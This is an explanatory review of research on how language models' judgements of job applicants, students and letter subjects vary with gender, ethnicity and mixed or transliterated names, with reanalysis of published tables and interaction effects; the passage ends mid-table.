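The best evidence that an average can conceal opposite biases comes from *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026), a study of résumé writing and screening led by Kenza Elass of Bocconi University. In the study, six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gender gap in screening was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and had an advantage in some female-dominated ones.

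The gaps were modest but could affect who was selected. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the AI researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré puts the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where women make up less than 10% of workers, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Carrasco Farré argues that earlier studies contradicted one another because the direction of the gap depends on the occupation. An audit of mostly male occupations could find a bias against women, and an audit of mostly female occupations could find the reverse in the same model.

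This explanation is plausible for gender bias, and two other audits partly support it. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that women's callback rates followed the gender make-up of occupations. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, the size of the gender bias increased with the share of women the models expected in a job (r = 0.49), but the same models supplied both the ratings and the expected shares. A model's own stereotypes could therefore produce the correlation even if they do not match the real workforce.

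Other results do not fit this pattern. An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher whether the job usually employed many women or few. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a gap in favour of women in Mexican applications for chief financial officer, a job that men usually hold. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o rated men higher in healthcare and women higher in engineering. This is weak evidence, however, because the paper's table gives GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini identical scores, for men and for women, in all ten careers tested, which suggests a copying error.

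Some of these differences may come from how the résumés were produced. The models in the PNAS study wrote the résumés themselves, and a classifier could still identify the assigned gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed direct references to it. In most other audits, only the name, pronoun or label differed. Bot Mutiny also reports that results changed with the model and with how the researchers signalled gender.

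The PNAS study does not show whether race gaps differ between men and women. The preregistration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass et al., 2024), lists gender as the treatment and does not mention race. But an interaction between race and gender could cancel across occupations, just as a gender gap can. Suppose the race gap in engineering is −6 among men and −2 among women, while in nursing it is −2 among men and −6 among women. The interaction, measured as the gap among women minus the gap among men, is +4 in engineering and −4 in nursing. If the two occupations are weighted equally, the average race gap is −4 for both genders and the interaction is zero.

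Wilson and Caliskan's résumé-ranking audit comes closest to testing this possibility, because in two of the models it tested, the result for women varied by occupation while the result for men did not. But its counts of significant tests don't measure how much the interaction itself varied.

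## Does gender change how models rank students of different ethnic groups?

Most hiring audits compare Black and White applicants. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025), in *Name of Thrones*, studied students instead, and compared White, Hispanic, Chinese, Indian and Thai names. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to predict how students would do at school and work from their names alone.

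For each group, the researchers collected 50 girls' first names, 50 boys' first names and 50 surnames. They paired every first name with every surname, which gave 5,000 full names per group and 25,000 in all. An additional set, not counted in that total, combined White first names with other groups' surnames. The model predicted each student's school maths mark, score out of 150 in a national competition (the AMC 10) and chance of becoming a CEO on a scale from 0 to 10. It also suggested hourly pay for a research internship. The researchers used a regression to estimate the effects of ethnicity, gender and their interaction, and 1,000 bootstrap resamples (random redraws of the data) to measure the uncertainty.

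Each cell below gives the boys' average, then the difference for girls in brackets. "ns" marks differences that are not significant at the 5% level.

| | School maths | Competition | Hourly pay | Future CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 (+0.9) | 135.6 (−0.4, ns) | $20.4 (−0.3) | 7.7 (−0.1) |
| Indian | 85.6 (+1.4) | 128.4 (−1.0) | $20.1 (−0.5) | 7.1 (−0.4) |
| White | 84.7 (+2.0) | 133.9 (+1.0) | $20.1 (−0.2) | 7.2 (+1.1) |
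| Hispanic | 82.2 (+1.9) | 122.9 (+0.3) | $18.5 (−0.3) | 6.2 (+0.4) |
| Thai | 79.2 (+0.6) | 113.2 (−0.2, ns) | $17.9 (−0.1, ns) | 5.6 (+0.1, ns) |

### Who will become a CEO?

The CEO question gives the clearest interaction. Indian and White boys are nearly level, at 7.1 and 7.2. Being a girl subtracts 0.4 for Indian students and adds 1.1 for White students, so Indian girls average 6.7 and White girls 8.3. A gap of 0.1 among boys becomes a gap of 1.6 among girls. The same calculation for every group, with White students as the baseline, gives:

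| | Gap from White, boys | Gap from White, girls | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Chinese | +0.5 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Thai | −1.6 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Hispanic | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

The model scores Chinese boys above White boys but Chinese girls below White girls. An auditor who pooled boys and girls would find an average gap of only −0.1 and could conclude that the model rates Chinese and White students alike.

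All four interactions are negative because being a girl raises the rating more for White students than for any other ethnic group. White girls have the highest rating of the ten groups, which is odd if read as a forecast, since most chief executives are men. They also gain the most on the school maths and competition questions, though their lead over Hispanic girls in school maths is only 0.1.

### Higher marks and lower pay

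In all five ethnic groups, GPT-4o-mini predicts higher school maths marks for girls than for boys but suggests lower pay for them. An Indian girl gets a mark 1.4 points higher than an Indian boy's and an hourly wage 50 cents (about 2.5%) lower. The results for the maths competition favour girls in two groups, boys in one and neither clearly in the other two. The direction of the gender bias an audit finds therefore depends on which outcome it measures. The hiring audits found a similar split, with models rating women as more hireable but recommending lower salaries for them.

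The two questions also differ because the maths one asks for a prediction and the pay one asks for a recommendation. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo note that girls do tend to get better school marks, so the model may be repeating a real average in its maths answers. It would still be unfair to a boy if a teacher used the prediction as his grade. On the pay question, a real pay gap would not justify recommending unequal pay.

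Gender changes the ethnic gaps in pay very little. The largest interaction between gender and ethnicity, relative to White students, is −$0.30, for Indian students. By comparison, White boys receive $2.20 an hour more than Thai boys.

### One "Asian" category or three?

On all four questions, the model ranked Chinese boys first among boys and Thai students last among both boys and girls. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo had expected it to rank White names first, the three Asian groups next and Hispanic names last, based on the "model minority" stereotype that Asian Americans as a whole do unusually well at school.

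A single Asian category would have hidden the stereotype, which the model applies to Chinese names and, less strongly, to Indian ones. Averaged over both genders, the model predicts school maths marks of 88.3 for Chinese students, 86.3 for Indian students and 79.5 for Thai students. Weighting the three groups equally gives an Asian average of 84.7, one point below the White average of 85.7.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo interpret the Thai results as a disadvantage for Southeast Asians generally, but Vietnamese or Filipino names could give different results. The model may also have responded to nationality. The study drew its names partly from national delegates to academic and music competitions, and a name such as Siwakorn Khandhawit may suggest a student who lives in Thailand. Lower pay would then partly reflect Thai wages, because the prompt does not specify a country.

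### Do the gender differences really differ?

The tests in the published tables compare each gender difference with zero, not with the gender differences in other ethnic groups. They do not show, for example, that White girls' +2.0 in school maths differs from Indian girls' +1.4.

On the CEO question, the published results are enough to show that the gender difference is not the same for White and Indian students, because the differences for White and Indian girls have opposite signs and both have p-values below 0.01. Each estimate is therefore at least 2.58 times its standard error, so the standard error is at most 1.1/2.58 ≈ 0.43 for White students and 0.4/2.58 ≈ 0.16 for Indian students. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the interaction (the gap between the two differences) is at most √(0.43² + 0.16²) ≈ 0.46. The interaction is 1.5, more than three times that.

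This calculation relies on the study's own standard errors, which are too small if the bootstrap treated the 2,500 full names per group and gender as independent, because those names share only 50 first names. Surnames cancel out of the interaction, since boys and girls share them. If first names within a group vary with a standard deviation of τ, that variation alone gives the interaction a standard error of 2τ/√50. For the CEO interaction of 1.5 to lie within two standard errors of zero, τ would have to be about 2.7 points, as large as the gap between the lowest-rated and highest-rated of the ten groups. The CEO interaction is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which first names the researchers drew, though the difference of −0.1 for Chinese girls could easily be one.

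Names could still cause a systematic error. Competition delegates probably come from richer families, though Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo expect this skew to be similar across the five groups. Any difference between boys' and girls' names also has to be the same in every group, as with social class in the hiring audits, or it creates a false interaction between gender and ethnicity. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the researchers share the name lists only on request, to protect the privacy of people with rare names.

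### A second run and a second model

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo reported the two maths questions again when they studied mixed names, and the ethnic gaps changed dramatically:

| Boys' average | White | Thai | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first results | 84.7 | 79.2 | −5.5 |
| School maths, second results | 81.2 | 80.8 | −0.4 |
| Competition, first results | 133.9 | 113.2 | −20.7 |
| Competition, second results | 122.8 | 121.8 | −1.0 |

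The prompts may explain the change. In the sample prompts in Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's preprint, the model scores several students at once, so a student's score may depend on who else is on the list. Adding students with mixed names could have changed the comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran found a related problem in their audit. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the choice between ratings and rankings had effects that rivalled the demographic ones.

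The interactions were more stable than the ethnic gaps. In both sets of results, girls in all four other groups gained less than White girls, or lost more, on both maths questions. These eight comparisons all use the same White students as the baseline, so they are not independent. The interactions also changed in size, with the one between Chinese and White students in school maths going from −1.1 to −3.1.

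Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, gave the opposite result. It mostly refused to answer the school maths and CEO questions but predicted competition scores. Its predictions were 3.2 points lower for White girls than for White boys, the only significant gender difference in the five groups. In the other four groups, girls' scores were either less far below boys' or higher, so all four interaction terms, which compare each group's gender gap with that of White students, were positive. Thai names again ranked last, and the model again suggested lower pay for girls than for boys in every group except the Chinese one. The two models' results were more similar for Thai names and girls' pay than for how gender changes ethnic gaps.

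Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo left out Black names because many Black Americans have surnames that are indistinguishable from White ones, so neither model's results can confirm or refute the finding from hiring that GPT-3.5 penalised Black men but not Black women.

### From a name to a piece of work

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo acknowledge that their prompts cannot show how much a name matters when a model has real work to judge, such as an essay a teacher wants graded.

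*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) tested how bias changes as a model learns more about a student. Six newer models acted as school counsellors and used a scale from 1 to 4 to answer questions about invented students. Each description either called the student just "a student" or added one of 14 labels, eight of which combined race and gender. Some descriptions contained only the label, others added vague praise or criticism, and others gave school marks and attendance.

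A label changed the answer by an average of 0.19 points, up or down, when descriptions were vague, and by 0.07 when they included concrete figures. For the racial groups, the average change fell from 0.15 points when the prompt gave only the label to 0.06 when it also gave average marks and attendance. Prompts that give only a label therefore probably exaggerate the bias that students would face in a well-documented decision. But DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when the prompt included average marks and attendance.

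The study covers combinations of race and gender, but it compares each labelled group with the unlabelled student, so it does not test whether gender changes the effect of race. When given only a label, the models rated Asian girls 0.36 points and African American girls 0.37 points above the unlabelled student in college counselling. Determining whether gender mattered would also require the matching figures for boys and for White students. Adamczyk and colleagues have published all 243,000 responses, so other researchers could calculate the interaction.

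The study also suggests that GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide to OpenAI's later models. GPT-5.2 had the least bias of the six models tested. It gave only one of the 14 groups, working-class students, an average rating significantly different from the unlabelled student's. The smaller GPT-5-nano was close to the average for the six.

### Grading and feedback

Studies of essay grading mostly examine one attribute at a time. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, the model also used in *Name of Thrones*, on real essays. It found some differences in scoring accuracy by gender and between White students and others, but these were generally smaller than with a conventional machine-learning method. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared scoring errors by race and by age and found little bias in most of the models it tested. *Does the Prompt-based Large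 Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found an overall gender effect of −0.031 (standard error 0.034), which is indistinguishable from zero.

Studies of real essays, like records of real hiring, cannot separate the model's response to identity from differences in what people submitted. An older experiment avoided this problem but did not vary gender. According to the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different student profiles, and the scores changed with race, social class and type of school.

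*Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment* (2026) combined gender with ethnicity in a Chilean university course that used a model to help assess students. It compared results by gender, Indigenous background and working hours, but the course had only 55 students. Even if the students were split equally into four groups by gender and Indigenous background, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of 4σ/√55 ≈ 0.54σ, where σ is the standard deviation of marks within a group. The interaction would have to be about 1.5σ for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and most plausible biases are far smaller.

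A model's written feedback can differ between groups of students even when it gives no mark. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 eighth-grade essays and changed only the description of the student. Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian or female received more praise and less constructive criticism than those labelled White or male. A higher rating is not always an advantage, because a student who hears only praise has less to learn from.

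Tan and colleagues varied race and gender labels separately. In an additional check, they replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, which signal both attributes, and found smaller and less consistent effects. This is another reason not to assume that a strong response to a name alone would carry over to an essay with a name on it.

### Recommendation letters

Recommendation letters provide better evidence on the interaction. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, asked three models to write reference letters for people whose race and gender the prompt stated, with five names for each combination. A classifier then labelled each sentence as "agentic", which means that it presents the person as assertive and in charge, or "communal", which means warm and helpful. The scores below are the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal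 ones:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race gap, men | Race gap, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 19.75 | 13.49 | 10.24 | 4.67 | −6.26 | −5.57 | +0.69 |
| Mistral | 9.13 | −0.83 | −2.91 | −5.25 | −9.96 | −2.34 | +7.62 |
| Llama 3 | 25.84 | 13.00 | 16.63 | 5.48 | −12.84 | −11.15 | +1.69 |

In ChatGPT's letters, gender and racial biases add up almost exactly. Black women have the lowest score, 4.67, which is slightly higher than the 3.98 predicted by adding the two biases. The gender gap is between 8.8 and 9.7 points in all four racial groups that Wan and Chang tested, which included Hispanic and Asian people.

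Wan and Chang conclude that intersectional bias is greater than racial or gender bias alone. They measure it by the variance of the scores across all eight combinations of race and gender, so this measure also includes the separate racial and gender biases. In ChatGPT's letters, gender accounts for about 81% of that variance, race for 19% and the interaction between them for 0.1%.

In Mistral's letters, by contrast, the gap between Black and White people is about four times as large among men as among women. This resembles GPT-3.5's treatment of Black men in hiring, although here Black women also score below White women. However, Mistral scores Hispanic men almost level with White men, but Hispanic women 4.4 points below White women. With five names per group and no published standard errors for these averages, either difference could partly reflect the choice of names.

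A newer audit, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026), used 30 pairs of prompts to test letters that ChatGPT-5.0 wrote for applicants to surgical training. It varied only gender, so it cannot update the results above.

### College admissions

Colleges have begun to use AI to help read essays and review transcripts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). Audits of admissions decisions have examined several attributes, but usually one at a time. *FairCoder* (2025), which tests models through coding tasks, found that most models favoured female applicants, and separately found a preference for Asian and Hispanic applicants. The Manhattan Institute found that most models made favourable decisions, including on university admissions, slightly more often for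 women. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, by Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, used 30,000 invented applicants to study social class.

As in the hiring audits, these separate preferences do not show whether gender matters equally in every ethnic group. The design used in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) could test this with little extra work. The paper rewrites each applicant's essays, references and résumé in a male and a female version, both with names from the applicant's home country. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of gender for each applicant, and averaging those effects by country would show whether gender matters more for applicants from some countries than others. Applicants from different countries also submit different applications, so explaining such a difference would require changing the apparent country while keeping the rest of the application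 the same.

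## What happens to people whose names cross cultures?

The audits so far put each person in one racial group and one gender. A student called Sam Khandhawit, who has a White-sounding first name and a Thai surname, does not fit this scheme. Auditors usually avoid such names because they want each name to clearly indicate one group.

Two audits can also put the same person in different groups. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used first names such as Mei, Yuki and Minji to signal that someone was Asian. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), which tested the safety training of Llama 2, used surnames instead, because many people of Asian descent in the United States go by an Americanised name. Someone named Grace Nguyen would count as Asian under the second method but not under the first.

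The difficulty goes beyond names. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) distinguishes the race a person identifies with, the race other people observe, and the race the person believes others see. When these differ, a single label records at most one of them. For example, a woman may identify as both Black and White while strangers see her only as Black.

### White first names with other surnames

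*Name of Thrones* is unusual because it tested mixed names, which join a first name typical of one ethnic group to a surname typical of another. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo made 20,000 names by combining 100 White first names, half of them girls', with 50 Chinese, 50 Indian, 50 Thai and 50 Hispanic surnames. They expected the White first names to raise GPT-4o-mini's predictions, though not equally in every group.

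The arrows below show how the average prediction changes when a White first name replaces one from the same group as the surname:

| Surname | School maths, boys | School maths, girls | Competition, boys | Competition, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 → 84.0 (−2.1) | 86.8 → 87.1 (+0.3) | 131.3 → 131.5 (+0.2) | 130.6 → 131.0 (+0.4) |
| Indian | 83.2 → 81.7 (−1.5) | 86.0 → 85.3 (−0.7) | 127.1 → 124.6 (−2.5) | 124.7 → 124.9 (+0.2) |
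| Thai | 80.8 → 81.1 (+0.3) | 82.5 → 84.3 (+1.8) | 121.8 → 122.2 (+0.4) | 119.8 → 122.3 (+2.5) |
| Hispanic | 80.8 → 80.9 (+0.1) | 84.3 → 84.2 (−0.1) | 122.2 → 121.5 (−0.7) | 121.9 → 121.8 (−0.1) |
| White (for comparison) | 81.2 | 85.0 | 122.8 | 123.1 |

Thai girls gain on both questions. Chinese boys lose 2.1 points in school maths, and Indian boys lose on both questions. According to the paper's abstract, Western first names improve the standing of East and Southeast Asian students, "particularly for girls", but the gains that support this claim for East Asian students are less than half a point.

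The paper does not report a statistical test of these changes. For a rough check, let τ again be the standard deviation of first names' average scores within a list. Surnames cancel out, so the difference between two lists of 50 first names has a standard error of τ√(2/50) = 0.2τ. The Thai girls' gain of 1.8 would be within two standard errors of zero only if τ were at least 4.5 points, which would be a wide spread given that the school averages in the table range from 80.8 to 87.1. The Chinese girls' gain of 0.3 would be within two standard errors even if τ were as small as 0.75, so it could easily be due to chance in which names were on the lists.

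The shift between the study's two sets of results is a larger worry. It lowered White boys' average in school maths by 3.5 points, more than any change in school marks in the table. Thai girls' average rose from 79.8 to 82.5 with no change of name, and that 2.7-point rise is larger than the 1.8 points they gain from a White first name. The table compares names within one set of results, so the shift does not cancel the gain, but repeating the experiment might produce a different gain.

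In these results, a White first name affects boys and girls differently. It lowers Chinese boys' scores by 2.1 points and raises Chinese girls' scores by 0.3, a difference of 2.4. But this may be due to the particular White first names used. Girls with White first names outscore boys with White first names by 3.8 points when the surname is White, and by 3.1 to 3.6 points when it is Chinese, Indian, Thai or Hispanic. With Chinese first names, the girls' lead is only 0.7. The gender gap therefore depends mostly on the first name, not the surname. Every mixed group uses the same 100 first names, so if the girls' names happened to sound more studious than the boys', girls would appear to benefit more from mixing across the groups.

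### Dilution or escape?

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo explain the results with research on category crossing, including a 2005 study of French gastronomy by Rao, Monin and Durand. The theory is that something that belongs to two categories can seem a poor example of both or combine the strengths of each. By this reasoning, a White first name might dilute the academic reputation that Chinese boys and Indian students otherwise enjoy. It might also help Chinese and Thai girls escape a stereotype of Asian women as submissive, passive and quiet, and help Thai boys escape stereotypes about Southeast Asians.

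Both kinds of stereotype occur in language models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* found that models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident and less sociable. However, the two explanations together fit any result, because a loss can be attributed to dilution and a gain to escape.

Llama 3.2 helps here because it ranks the groups differently. These are its predictions for the maths competition, with the change in suggested hourly pay alongside:

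| Surname | Competition, boys | Competition, girls | Pay, boys | Pay, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91.1 → 92.4 (+1.3) | 93.2 → 91.8 (−1.4) | +$1.00 | −$0.20 |
| Indian | 95.4 → 95.3 (−0.1) | 94.3 → 94.4 (+0.1) | +$0.50 | +$0.30 |
| Thai | 84.5 → 87.6 (+3.1) | 84.7 → 87.4 (+2.7) | +$1.00 | +$0.80 |
| Hispanic | 88.7 → 89.3 (+0.6) | 87.1 → 88.8 (+1.7) | +$0.20 | −$0.30 |
| White (for comparison) | 94.7 | 91.5 | | |

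With Llama, a White first name raises Chinese boys' scores and lowers Chinese girls', the reverse of GPT-4o-mini's school marks. Most results in both tables fit a simple explanation, that a mixed name tends to score between the two kinds of name it combines. This is more plausible than Chinese girls escaping a stereotype in one model and losing a favourable one in the other. Llama scores Chinese boys below White boys and Chinese girls above White girls, so a White first name moves both groups towards the White averages. Across the two models, 16 of the 24 maths averages for mixed names lie between the matching White average and the average for the surname's own group, and the other eight fall outside that range by 0.7 points or less.

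"Dilution" and "escape" may describe the same movement towards the White average, and these data cannot separate them. One result counts against general dilution, the idea that a White first name weakens the whole academic stereotype. In the competition question, GPT-4o-mini gives boys with a Chinese surname and a White first name 131.5 points, as many as boys with fully Chinese names and 8.7 more than White boys. General dilution should have lowered their score on this question as well as in school maths.

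Name popularity is a third possible explanation. Bhetwal and colleagues found that models prefer popular first names, and common American names probably appear in far more English text than Thai names do. This could explain the Thai students' gains, but not the Chinese boys' loss in school maths.

To find out whether crossing categories matters in itself, the experiment would need the opposite combination as well, an ethnic first name with a White surname. For girls' school marks, the Thai and White names give three of the four cells:

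| | White surname | Thai surname |
|---|---|---|
| White first name | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| Thai first name | not tested | 82.5 |

If the effects of first names and surnames add up, a girl with a Thai first name and a White surname should score 82.5 + 85.0 − 84.3 = 83.2. A lower score would mean the model penalises the mix itself, and a higher one would mean it favours the mix. This is the same calculation as for the interaction between race and gender, with first name and surname in place of those two attributes. To explain the girls' gains as an escape from a stereotype, researchers would also have to ask the model to rate how confident or passive each student seems, and check whether a White first name changes that rating.

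Mixing cultures has a clearer effect in a benchmark that uses pictures, though there it lowers the models' accuracy rather than harming the person. Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, started with photographs of people with food, clothes or festivals from five countries, and replaced each person with someone of another apparent ethnicity. They then asked three models that can read images to name the country. Accuracy fell by about 7.6 percentage points on average, but by only about 2 when the new person resembled the country's usual population. In GPT-4o, the difference reached 58 points for the less documented cultures, Azerbaijan and Myanmar. The editing may have damaged some images, but damage alone would not explain why the drop depended on who replaced whom. The models evidently use a person's appearance to identify the food or the clothes, and do worse when the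 two suggest different cultures.

### Whitened résumés and changed surnames

Some job seekers change their names because they expect a name to affect how employers respond. In *Whitened Resumes* (2016), Kang, DeCelles, Tilcsik and Jun studied applicants who remove or soften signs of their race by using a different name or leaving out experience that suggests it. According to Quartz, the researchers applied for 1,600 entry-level jobs with invented résumés from Black and Asian applicants. The University of Toronto reports that whitened résumés were more than twice as likely to get a callback. Employers whose advertisements mentioned diversity treated unwhitened résumés no better than other employers did.

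Those effects are far larger than the ones in *Name of Thrones*, where the largest gain in school maths is about 2% of the mark. The two measures differ, because a callback works like a cutoff and can magnify a small change in an employer's opinion. Whitening a résumé can also involve changing more than the name. The effects also differ in direction, since whitening helped applicants with employers, whereas a White first name lowered some of GPT-4o-mini's predictions. A student who takes a Western name because it helps with employers could therefore lose marks with a model that predicts higher marks for Chinese names.

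Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite a 2006 study by Arai and Skogman Thoursie, in which immigrants in Sweden who exchanged a foreign surname for a Swedish-sounding or neutral one, such as Lindberg, earned 26% more than those who kept theirs. Anyone who changed only their surname would have had a foreign first name and a Swedish-sounding or neutral surname, the combination that *Name of Thrones* left out. But people choose whether to change their surname, and those who do may differ from those who don't in their plans or type of work. Experiments that swap names at random avoid this problem.

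Comparing siblings reduces the influence of family background. Brothers share a surname and a home, so their first names are a more plausible cause of differences between them. *Name of Thrones* cites Figlio's 2005 research on teachers' expectations, in which a boy named Damarcus scored 1.1 percentiles lower in maths and reading than his brother Dwayne, but 0.75 higher than his brother Da'Quan. However, Fryer and Levitt (2004) found that the link between names and later outcomes disappeared once they took people's backgrounds into account. Both findings can be true, because a name can affect how someone treats a person on a particular occasion without measurably affecting that person's life as a whole.

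### One name in two scripts

A Thai student who applies to an American college usually has a name written in both Thai and Latin letters. An audit that classifies people by ethnicity and gender treats the two versions as the same name. In *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) tested whether models also treat them as the same.

The study used 45,000 names from nine groups: Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai, White, Black and Hispanic. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, predicted each person's maths competition score and rated how authentic the person was. The prompts were in English with names in Latin letters, in Chinese with names in Latin letters or Chinese characters, and in Thai with names in Latin or Thai letters. With two models, two questions and five combinations of language and script, the study collected 900,000 responses.

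The study ranks the nine groups in each condition and compares the rankings with Spearman's correlation, ρ. It equals 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n groups, with d as the number of places each group moves,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which for nine groups is 1 − Σd²/120. The maths rankings compare as follows:

| Conditions compared | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
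|---|---|---|
| Latin letters, different prompt languages | 0.94 on average | at least 0.90 |
| Chinese characters and Thai letters | 0.97 | at least 0.90 |
| Latin letters and a non-Latin script | 0.66 on average | at least 0.90 |

GPT's ranking hardly changes with the language of the prompt as long as the names stay in Latin letters, but it does change when the names are written in another script. In Thai prompts, Chinese names rank first in Latin letters and sixth in Thai letters. That drop alone lowers the rank correlation ρ by 25/120, or about 0.21. White names rise from third place in Latin letters to first in both other scripts. DeepSeek ranks Chinese names first and Russian names second in every condition, with White, Hispanic and Black names in the last three places, in that order.

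Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo call GPT's pattern "script-gated bias" and suggest that a script may signal the cultural setting, but they have not tested this. They also say that changing the script can produce inversely correlated rankings. For maths, however, the average rank correlation of 0.66 indicates a substantial reordering, not a reversal. Rank correlations also ignore the size of the gaps, so two groups with almost equal scores can swap places after a tiny score change.

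The authenticity ratings changed more. GPT ranked Thai names last of the nine in English, but first when both the prompt and the names were in Thai. DeepSeek's ranking also changed. In Thai prompts, it ranked Thai names fifth when they were written in Latin letters and first when they were in Thai letters, so its stability on maths does not extend to all its judgements of people.

These rankings compare people whose names are all in the same script, so they do not show whether a student would do better by writing a name in Thai letters when other applicants use Latin ones. The study also leaves out mixed names and reports no results by gender, although half the names are women's. In maths, GPT ranks White names above Thai names, while DeepSeek ranks them below. If mixed names score between White and Thai names, Sam Khandhawit's White first name would help with GPT and hurt with DeepSeek.

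### What a mixed name does not reveal

A person could come to have a name like Sam Khandhawit, with an English first name and a Thai surname, in several ways. Sam may have a Thai father and a White mother, or two Thai parents who liked an English name. Sam may also have been born Sam Richardson and taken the surname Khandhawit through marriage, or been adopted by a Thai family. Western first names are also common in Hong Kong, and many Filipino families have Spanish surnames because of colonial rule. A mixed name therefore only sometimes indicates that a person is multiracial.

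Most multiracial people don't have a name that crosses cultures. In the US surname data that Wei and colleagues used, about 2.4 million people are called Smith. Roughly 71% of them are White, 23% are Black and 2% are multiracial. For more than 50,000 people, then, the surname Smith doesn't indicate that they are multiracial, and a first name such as Anna wouldn't either.

*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that models make significant assumptions about a user's cultural identity from a name in the prompt. Those assumptions could be wrong for someone who took a spouse's surname.

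### Tests that state a multiracial identity

A label such as "multiracial woman" would avoid the guesswork, but few tests use one, and most of those that do don't measure how a model evaluates the person. Many audits that label people explicitly have no multiracial category. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on patients of each sex, but its racial comparisons cover only Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients.

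Some datasets label multiracial people as a single race. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) notes that the MORPH-II collection of photographs labels them as only Black or only White. A classifier trained on these labels may put all multiracial people in the Black category, and an audit that relied on the same labels could not detect the error.

Image generators show a similar tendency. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion to depict people with various identities. Two versions gave multiracial people dark skin, although most multiracial Americans identify as White and another race. The paper treats this as hypodescent, the practice of assigning multiracial people to the more stigmatised of their groups. Earlier researchers had found hypodescent in CLIP, a model that Stable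 Diffusion builds on. If a language model did the same when scoring applicants, a person labelled "Black and White" would receive a Black applicant's score instead of a score between those of Black and White applicants.

Language models rarely generate multiracial people when the prompt doesn't specify race. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had four models generate workers in 41 occupations. Fewer than 1% of the workers had more than one racial or ethnic label, though the prompt allowed it. The share is higher in official US figures, mainly because they count Hispanic workers who also report a race as having more than one label. The gap is therefore little evidence of whether models underrepresent people who are, for example, both Black and White.

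In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) do label some people as mixed race. They wrote 2,700 short biographies of users that varied race, gender, age, education and political ideology. Ten language models then answered survey questions on topics such as immigration and gun control. A user's stated ideology shifted the answers much more than race or gender did. The experiment crosses race with gender, as an intersectional audit should, but the labelled person is the user asking the questions, and the experiment measures the model's political stance rather than its evaluation of that person. Giving the same label to a job applicant or a student would take only a small change to the design.

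## Why would a model judge the same race differently by gender?

GPT-3.5 scored Black men below White men but did not score Black women below White women. In other models, the effect of race did not depend on gender, or depended on it in the opposite direction. Separate biases against Black applicants and in favour of women can't explain GPT-3.5's pattern, because together they would produce the same racial gap among men and women. A model could have learned the pattern from what people write, or its developers could have introduced it in post-training, when they teach a model how to answer.

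### Three theories from research on people

Many people associate being Black with masculinity and being Asian with femininity. Bao and Gries, in *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, review experiments in which people categorised the faces of Black men and Asian women faster and more accurately than those of Black women and Asian men. In *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes*, children and adults were slower to categorise Black women as women than they were to categorise White or Asian women as women. *Asian Men and Black Women Hold Weaker Race-Gender Associations* tracked people's mouse movements as they categorised faces. White, Black, Hispanic and East Asian participants all took about 20 milliseconds longer to categorise Black women's faces than Black men's.

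Such a stereotype does not automatically produce an interaction. If a model took off one point for each step of perceived masculinity, and a Black name added two steps for both genders, Black men and Black women would each lose two points. But suppose the model gives its best score to a moderate level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and takes off one point for each step away from it:

| | White women | Black women | White men | Black men |
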